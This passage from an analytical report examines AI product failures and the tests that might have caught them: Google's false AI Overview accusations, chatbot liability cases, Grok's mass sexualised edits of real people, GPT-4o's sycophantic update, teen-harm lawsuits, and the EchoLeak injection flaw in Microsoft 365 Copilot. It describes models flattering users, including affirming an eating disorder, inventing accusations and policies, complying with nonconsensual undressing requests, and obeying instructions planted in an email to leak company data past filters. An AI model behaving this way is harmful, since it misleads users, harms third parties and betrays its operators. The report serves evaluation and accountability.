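4. The system fails if it accuses any reputable business on the strength of a page about another firm. It also fails if it stops warning people about the firms in the second group.

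The last condition prevents the system from passing by saying nothing bad about anyone, which would deprive people of valid warnings. If the system made no false accusations against a random sample of 100 reputable businesses, the 3/n bound would still allow for false accusations against up to about 3% of such businesses, which could be many firms.

Nobody could test every company name before launch, so the system would also need to check its output while it runs. The court described the principle of comparing the text with its sources. In the Munich case, a search for the shop's name in the law firm's article would have found nothing, and the system could then have withheld the summary. This crude check would miss a false claim based on a page that mentions both businesses, and it could block a true statement about a company that trades under several names. A second model or a person would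 have to judge those cases.

This error probably occurred often for this query. The publishers showed the court texts from three dates over three weeks, all with similar accusations, though they may have left out searches that produced nothing harmful. The judgment mentions no test for confusion between similar names, and it is unknown whether Google ever ran one. The court noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked several of the accusations at all.

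That gap was not why Google lost, because under German law an order to stop an infringement does not depend on fault. The court had to decide whether the statements were unlawful, whether they were Google's and whether they might be repeated. Excellent test records would not have changed those answers, and the publishers did not have to prove that the tests were poor. The judgment is therefore good evidence that the output was false, but it shows little about how carefully Google had evaluated the product.

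A claim for damages would be different, because German law generally requires intent or negligence. Fault also matters in US defamation law. In *Walters*, OpenAI called an expert to describe its work on reducing fabrications. The court gave OpenAI credit for that work and rejected the argument that releasing a model that can fabricate is negligent in itself. Where fault matters, a company's testing records could help decide the outcome.

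### Three other disputes

Courts in two of the following cases have ruled against the company that offered the chatbot. The third is still only an allegation.

| Dispute | The output at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada | A chatbot promised a discount that passengers could claim after buying a ticket. | Decided in February 2024: the airline had to pay C$812.02. |
| Clinic chatbot, Hamm, Germany | A chatbot gave two doctors specialist titles that they did not hold. | Decided on 12 May 2026, but the court allowed a further appeal. |
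| *LTL LED v. Google*, United States | An AI Overview reported a state lawsuit against a solar company. | Alleged: the case went back to a Minnesota court in January 2026. |

Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* recounts that Air Canada argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission".

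The Hamm case concerned Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors well known on German social media. A consumer organisation objected that the chatbot on its website presented them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible for its answers, regardless of the data it was trained on or drew from. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take up the question.

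In *LTL LED*, the solar company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, alleges that Google's summary falsely reported a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company says it can document cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. It is claiming between $110 million and $210 million, so even a win on liability would leave a large dispute over damages. The case is harder for the developer than *Walters* because members of the public saw the claim beside apparent sources.

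### What a business should prepare for

Google both developed and deployed AI Overviews, but a clinic or an airline may only have bought a chatbot from someone else. The Canadian and Hamm rulings suggest that buying a chatbot from another company will not protect a deployer from claims over what it tells customers. A 2025 California law, described by DLA Piper, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation or whether they could have foreseen the harm.

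Companies that offer AI search need a complaints process that works. Google first referred the publishers' lawyers to another form, then asked for more information 22 days after the complaint. A similar text was still online in the meantime. The law firm Grünecker's comparison of the Munich and Berlin rulings, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), advises companies to make sure they can trace an answer to its sources, investigate complaints and suppress false output. Companies also need to keep a record of the answers their systems display, because staff who try the query later may see a different answer and wrongly conclude that the complaint was mistaken.

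Commentators disagree over how far liability should go. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a company should answer for its AI as it would for a human employee, even if this makes some products unprofitable. They estimate that Google's summaries contain 16,000 errors a second. This estimate applies an error rate of about 10% to more than five trillion searches a year. It assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower. Grünecker is concerned that companies might block too much if they had to answer for every generated text as their own. A search engine could, for instance, stop summarising complaints about any business, even a dishonest one. The check against sources that the Munich court described would reduce that risk, because it gives the company a reason to remove only unsupported accusations.

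Insurance can cover part of the loss. In May 2025, according to PYMNTS, Lloyd's of London launched policies for losses from AI errors through the startup Armilla. The policies cover court claims by customers or other people harmed by an AI product that performs badly. A case like *LTL LED*, with a large claim for damages, seems to fit them better than the Munich case, where the main costs are legal fees, product changes and possible fines.

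A business's ordinary liability policy may not cover claims over what its AI produces. The insurer may have excluded claims that arise from AI, and a policy written for injuries and property damage may not cover harm to a stranger's reputation or a discount that a chatbot invented. Before launch, the business should ask the insurer in writing about each of these, whether coverage depends on particular tests, and whether it pays for defending a claim that seeks only an injunction.

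## Grok on X: sexualised images of real people

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and Musk also owns X. By outside estimates, Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures over the next eleven days, mostly of women and some of children. As with Google's false summary, people could be harmed without ever using the product, but here the fault was that the chatbot did what its users asked, not that it misunderstood them.

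### How the pictures spread

xAI had just added an editing feature that changed a photograph according to a typed instruction. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests, so nobody needed a jailbreak. Some users asked for worse. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes how Grok accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. It also put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis.

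Nudification apps, which edit photos to undress people, existed before this. Typically, users received the picture privately and had to publish it somewhere else. Grok posted its edits from its own account on X, so a single request both made the picture and published it. Other users could see that the request had worked and copy the wording.

According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk at first joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. The New York Times (2026) reported that within days the nonconsensual images outnumbered those in other websites' collections of sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated pictures of real people.

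### Estimating the number

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that has also tested how chatbots answer violent requests, published the best-known estimate on 22 January 2026. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The images dated from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's table, in which 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised. The group identified 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling both counts up to all the images gives:

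(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

(101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

A random sample of this size gives a precise estimate of the first number, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The second number is based on only 101 pictures, so its 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

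These ranges do not account for classification errors, which matter most for the images of children because the sample contains so few. If the software wrongly flagged one image in a thousand and nobody caught the errors, 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. The software could also have missed some images of children, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

Two other studies make the overall scale believable. For *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images that contained women and the other to judge whether they were sexual. People then checked a selection. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*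 (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53% contained people in minimal attire, of whom 81% appeared to be women. That is about 43% of the images, close to the newspaper's figure, though minimal attire is a different criterion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% is higher partly because it includes men and children.

These percentages do not show how many people consented, because image-classification software cannot tell whether the person pictured agreed. Some commentators also state the figure for children too firmly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the sample supports an estimate of about 23,000, not a minimum. A sexualised picture of someone who looks like a child also may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

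The count covers only public posts on X, but Grok also has a standalone app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### What X and xAI had assessed

The evidence about the companies' precautions comes from sources of very different strength, most of which Vergnolle brings together.

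| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| None of X's three annual EU risk reports mentions or assesses Grok. | Documented: Vergnolle examined the reports. |
| One of those reports calls the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". | Documented: Vergnolle quotes the report. |
| Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. | Reported: the Washington Post, from internal documents. |
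| xAI failed to put "industry-standard guardrails" in place. | Alleged: a complaint in a lawsuit against xAI. |
| xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. | Alleged: a lawsuit that the Guardian covered in September 2026. |

The missing reports are good evidence that X did not assess Grok where EU law calls for it. They do not prove that nobody tested the editing feature, because X wrote the reports, but xAI developed Grok and could have run tests that X never mentioned.

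A team of two or three people could not have examined every risk of a product with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, but it could easily have checked whether the feature would put a stranger in a bikini. A tester could have submitted photographs of a few dozen consenting adults to the public version of the feature, with the plainest requests to undress them. If Grok complied with half of these requests, the chance that it would refuse ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The tester would also need to include harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a coat, so that the feature could not pass by refusing every edit.

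Testers need a different method for children, because they cannot lawfully try to generate abuse images. With parents' permission, they could give the safeguard that recognises children ordinary photographs of clothed children and count how many it detected, without generating any images.

This test has a drawback for legitimate users. Someone may want to see how swimwear would look on them, and the software cannot easily verify that a photograph shows the person making the request. Refusing all such edits of real people would prevent this use, but a developer that permits them needs a reliable way to establish consent before publishing anything.

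The fault was so easy to trigger that xAI either ran no adequate test or went ahead despite the result. Vergnolle believes that the safeguards "were not missing by accident", and points to the "spicy mode" that Grok already offered for generating video. Musk's reposts also suggest that the company's owner did not at first see bikini edits as a fault. If xAI considered such edits acceptable, a test would have changed little unless someone had the authority to stop the launch. By early January the pictures were public, so the companies could learn of the problem without a test.

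### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok had failed in public six months earlier, after a much smaller change. On 8 July 2025, its account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it answered extremist posts with extremist replies.

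xAI found that the cause was separate from the underlying language model. Earlier tests of the model would therefore have given no warning, however thorough they were. xAI needed to test the account again with the new instructions, using a fixed set of provocative posts and comparing the replies before and after the change. The image editor was a larger change, because it gave the same account a new way to cause harm.

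### The duty to assess risks before launch

British and EU law both required X to consider such risks in advance. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content since 16 March 2025, nine months before the editing feature launched. Ofcom (2026), which enforces the Act, says platforms must also update their assessment before making any significant change to a service. Adding an image editor that publishes its results to a large social network looks like a significant change, though Ofcom has not yet ruled on it.

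The public cannot check whether X updated its assessment. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request, says platforms must complete an assessment but need not submit it unless the regulator formally asks. Ofcom withheld some of what it knew about X's compliance, but confirmed that it had not penalised X for failing to complete an assessment.

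The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for very large platforms such as X. Article 34 requires them to identify and analyse their systemic risks every year, and also before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Whether X assessed the editing feature before launching it therefore matters more than its annual reports.

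X's duty to assess risk also depends on whether Grok counts as part of the platform. Vergnolle identified three variants of Grok and concluded that it was either part of X's own service or a related system, so X had to include it in its risk assessment. If a platform could leave out a chatbot built into its service, the assessment would miss any risk the chatbot adds.

Neither law requires a test like the one above. A company could write a risk assessment without running the product, and its regulator would then have to decide whether the assessment was good enough. But it is hard to see how X could have judged the risk of Grok undressing real people in images, or shown that the risk had fallen, without trying the requests its users were likely to make.

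### The companies' response and later checks

X first put the responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from the start of January, in which X's safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Those users chose to make the pictures, and punishing them may deter others. But punishment comes after the harm, and it could not keep up with Grok, which made an average of 190 sexualised images a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

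On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then use it, and they were easier to identify, but subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. X restricted the feature itself on 14 January. The next day Ofcom welcomed X's assurance that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

Engadget noted on 22 January that Grok's standalone app reportedly still undressed real people in images. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters also found Grok still produced sexualised images when asked, even when the user had explicitly said that the person did not consent.

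In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about the safeguards on generation, because a platform can still host images that it would no longer generate. It does show that a company that fixes its generator still has to find and remove the earlier output.

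A fix needs to be tested everywhere people can use the model. After 14 January, testers who tried only the Grok account on X could have reported that the fix worked while the standalone app still had the fault.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It has reached no findings on the Grok images. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, which X corrected. Ofcom plans another update before the end of 2026. If it finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. The maximum fine is £18 million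 or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The standalone app largely falls outside this case. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, because a private exchange with a chatbot may fit none of those categories. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened an investigation into both companies on 3 February, covering how xAI developed Grok and whether it had suitable safeguards. Since 6 February, it has also been illegal in the UK to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent.

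The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and that X must submit a special risk report on Grok. The Commission also extended a case from December 2023 to cover the use of Grok in X's recommendations. It had not decided the image case by early December 2026. Vergnolle sees the outcome as a test of the whole law, because regulators who cannot enforce it against sexual images of children will struggle to enforce it against disinformation or addictive design, which are harder to prove illegal.

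California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January, as Common Sense Media (2026) notes in its risk assessment of Grok. The allegations in the lawsuits, over missing safeguards and training data, have not been proven. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites, but this is also unproven.

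### The EU ban on nudification tools

The images also helped prompt new legislation. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how the scandal led to calls for further protection under EU law. In July, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added a ban on nudification tools to its AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

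According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. A provider of a general-purpose system, such as Grok, breaks it if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this reliably. People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it to make the material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

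The law's explanatory notes, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, bring the ban close to a testing requirement. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The assessment must allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards. A provider would find it hard to demonstrate that its safeguards are adequate if it had never tested whether users could get its system to produce undressed images of someone.

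But the ban may not cover much of what Grok posted. The notes exclude partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show explicit activities. Many edits that put a woman in a bikini would therefore not be banned, though the notes do count exposed buttocks as an intimate part. A provider could comply and still let users humiliate people in the way that caused the outcry. Other laws, including the Digital Services Act and data protection law, would have to cover those pictures.

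Enforcement has also started slowly. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

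## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a tested model that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. Unlike xAI with Grok's image editor, OpenAI described its checks on the update in detail. It had run automated evaluations, expert trials, safety tests and a comparison among real users, but none of them specifically measured flattery.

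OpenAI explained the mistake twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison called this "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company had trained and tested the update, and disclosed that some of its testers had had doubts. Willison (2025) compared this second account to a good report on a service outage. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, but there is little reason to doubt the admission about the testers, because it makes the company look worse.

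### What the model told users

AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval, with replies that look better to the person judging them but are not. Gushing praise is the mild form, but OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

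*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. ChatGPT wrote affirmations that praised hunger. Someone with the disorder could have sent the same message. Because the user asked for the affirmations, the fault was partly that the model did not refuse.

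People tend to share the most striking replies, so the public examples cannot show how often the model behaved like this. OpenAI gave no failure rate in either account.

### How approval can teach a model to flatter

Training could produce a flattering model without anyone at OpenAI wanting one. In the second stage of training, which rewards good answers, software scores each reply with several reward signals. These might reflect whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

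The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

An invented example shows how a small shift in the balance can change the outcome. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. User approval gives the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on user approval and 1 − w the weight on the main signal, the total scores are:

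candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. Suppose w starts at zero and developers consider two changes that each add 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but together they raise w to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update combined newer data with changes to how feedback was used and to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The example simplifies this, since new data and memory do not act only through reward weights. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that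 it did so broadly.

### Four checks before release

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model before launch.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert trials | Whether experienced staff found the model helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers were concerned about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
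| Safety tests | Mainly whether a malicious user could cause direct harm, and also how the model answered questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Comparison among a small share of users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

The automated evaluations covered personality, but OpenAI concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery. The company's published principles, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage flattery, but OpenAI had no release test of whether the model followed that rule.

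OpenAI designed its safety tests mostly on the assumption that harm starts with a malicious user, an assumption Microsoft's red team has criticised in most research. With this update, an ordinary user could come to harm by asking for an opinion and believing the answer. OpenAI was also working on tests for fabrication and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It also ran red-team exercises for its most advanced models and risky new features, but did not state whether it ran one for this update.

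The user comparison was the weakest safeguard against flattery, though it involved real people. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also used, in part, to train the model. If users reward flattery, that bias will both make the model more flattering in training and raise its score in the comparison. The good result was therefore poor evidence that the training had gone well.

A comparison based on averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose one user in 10,000 is vulnerable enough that a chatbot's agreement could do real damage. A trial with 100,000 users would include about ten of them, too few to noticeably affect an average rating, and some of the ten might press thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and at the same rate 50,000 of them would be at risk.

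The remaining check was the expert testers, whom OpenAI had not explicitly asked to look for flattery, although it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. They noticed a change in tone but had no score for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few employees had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

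OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts is easier to understand than its lack of a test for flattery. A company that stopped every release over a vague objection would release very little, and testers may dislike a new tone just because it is new. But OpenAI could have investigated the doubts without dropping the update, by asking the testers for the replies that bothered them and spending a few days turning those replies into a test.

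This case involves two of the four ways evaluation can fall short. The testers had concentrated on other faults, and the company released the product despite a warning.

### The missing test

Testers can check a model for flattery without deciding how much praise a piece of work deserves. They ask the model the same question twice, with the user taking opposite sides. For example, the user is proud of a poem in one conversation and thinks the same poem is poor in the other. If the model calls the poem brilliant in the first conversation and clumsy in the second, its verdict depends on the user's opinion.

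Testing for harmful agreement requires a second set of conversations, in which the user is plainly wrong or about to do something dangerous, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. Testers run these conversations on both the old and the new version of the model. Reviewers who don't know which version wrote a reply then record whether the reply endorses the user's mistake.

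Even 100 such conversations could reveal a large change. Suppose the old version endorses 10 of the 100 mistakes and the new one 25. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much chance alone would move it, is about

√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 percentage points. The observed rise of 15 points is nearly three times as large, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A rise from 10 to 13 would be well within the range of chance, and the testers would need far more conversations to detect it.

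The set should also include users who are right, because a model trained to contradict everyone would be no improvement. Some conversations need to be long, with memory switched on. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, and testing only single questions would repeat that mistake.

OpenAI was already researching related problems, including emotional reliance on ChatGPT and models' tendency to mirror their users, but had not made this work part of its release process. If the flattery was as noticeable as the company described, a test for it would probably have exposed the problem. It is less certain that the result would have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already gone ahead despite its testers' doubts.

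### The withdrawal and the new release rules

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring feedback. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that real use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. New York City defended its business chatbot with much the same argument, but OpenAI's case is stronger because it acted within days. Users can also spot absurd praise more easily than false legal advice. Still, relying on users to find problems is a poor way to protect the people at greatest risk, because someone whom a chatbot has encouraged in a bad decision may be the least likely to object.

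The company announced several changes in May 2025:

- It would add tests for flattery to the release process.
- Problems with fabrication, deception, reliability or personality could stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user comparison looked good.
- Expert trials would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
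- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second change addresses the failure most directly, because it gives the testers' doubts formal weight. It still depends on managers being willing to delay a popular update. A trial with volunteers will help only if OpenAI reads their comments, because another count of approving ratings would have the same bias as before. The last change responds to a more basic complaint, that people who relied on ChatGPT had little warning its behaviour might change. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

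OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several default personalities. Offering that choice could work against long-term satisfaction if some users pick the personality that agrees with them most.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". In test conversations about suicide, disordered eating and impaired reality, the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The test assessed crisis support and did not score flattery. A chatbot could recommend a hotline every time and still endorse whatever else the user believed. But OpenAI's safety tests already covered suicide and health in 2025, so the rating suggests that testing a subject does not guarantee good answers about it.

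Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which reports the rating, argues that OpenAI would probably have caught the problem before release if the law had required it to assess such risks. The group campaigns for such a requirement, and notes that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Its argument calls for some caution, because OpenAI ran many tests on the April 2025 update and released it anyway. The group also wants companies to publish their results, which would at least let outsiders see what a company tested and what it left out.

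### Lawsuits over harm to vulnerable users

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That August, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the case would examine whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race.

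OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025 and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so that version cannot have contributed to his death. The allegation of a rushed release concerns an earlier version.

The first widely reported lawsuit of this kind was against Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families later sued, accusing the company of exposing their children to sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

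In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's. The families' claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court papers, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The settlements do not establish what caused the deaths or how Character.AI had tested its chatbots.

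While the cases were under way, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources and, from October 2025, restricted and eventually ended open-ended chats for users under 18. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed its cash shortage to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Public announcements were less specific, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) refers to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

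*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration. The company had revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026 and was losing about $8–9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year, or about $7 million a month, so computing alone cost more than the company earned in August. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) summarises the filings as showing that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

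The legal trouble made the company harder to sell. Its investment banker told the court that another bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors before the bankruptcy. They liked the product, but the feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The search produced one proposal, which the company could not use. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, notes that the banker was trying to persuade the judge to approve a short auction, which gave him a reason to stress how hard the search had been.

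The auction went better, perhaps because a buyer who goes through a bankruptcy court can avoid many of the seller's old liabilities. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform on 2 December with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won some of Character.AI's legal claims and a licence to some of its technology for $20 million. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

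## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a planted email that could leak company data

An AI model that can read a company's email and files creates another risk, because an outsider may be able to make it leak them. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a way to do this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025, and there is no known victim.

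### How the email could leak data

Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Copilot uses retrieval, so when an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and gives the model whatever looks relevant. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, describe how an attacker could have used this:

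1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions hidden in ordinary business text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model reads them together and follows the planted instructions.
3. The model puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's program requests that address automatically when it displays the answer, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

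Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. However, the attack depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that brought up the email. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the data at risk included chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in the company's online storage.

Microsoft had foreseen this kind of attack. Copilot had a filter to detect planted instructions, removed links to outside websites from its answers and restricted where its page could load images from. Aim got past all three. In Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss says Microsoft's defences failed because "AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big".

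### Severity, repair and harm

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores reflect an attack that would have been easy to carry out over a network, without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data, while the database's score covers only the leak.

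The repair took about five months, which Gruss considered very long. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. According to Gruss, it also took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of flaw to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes some links and images from outside messages, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of external communications.

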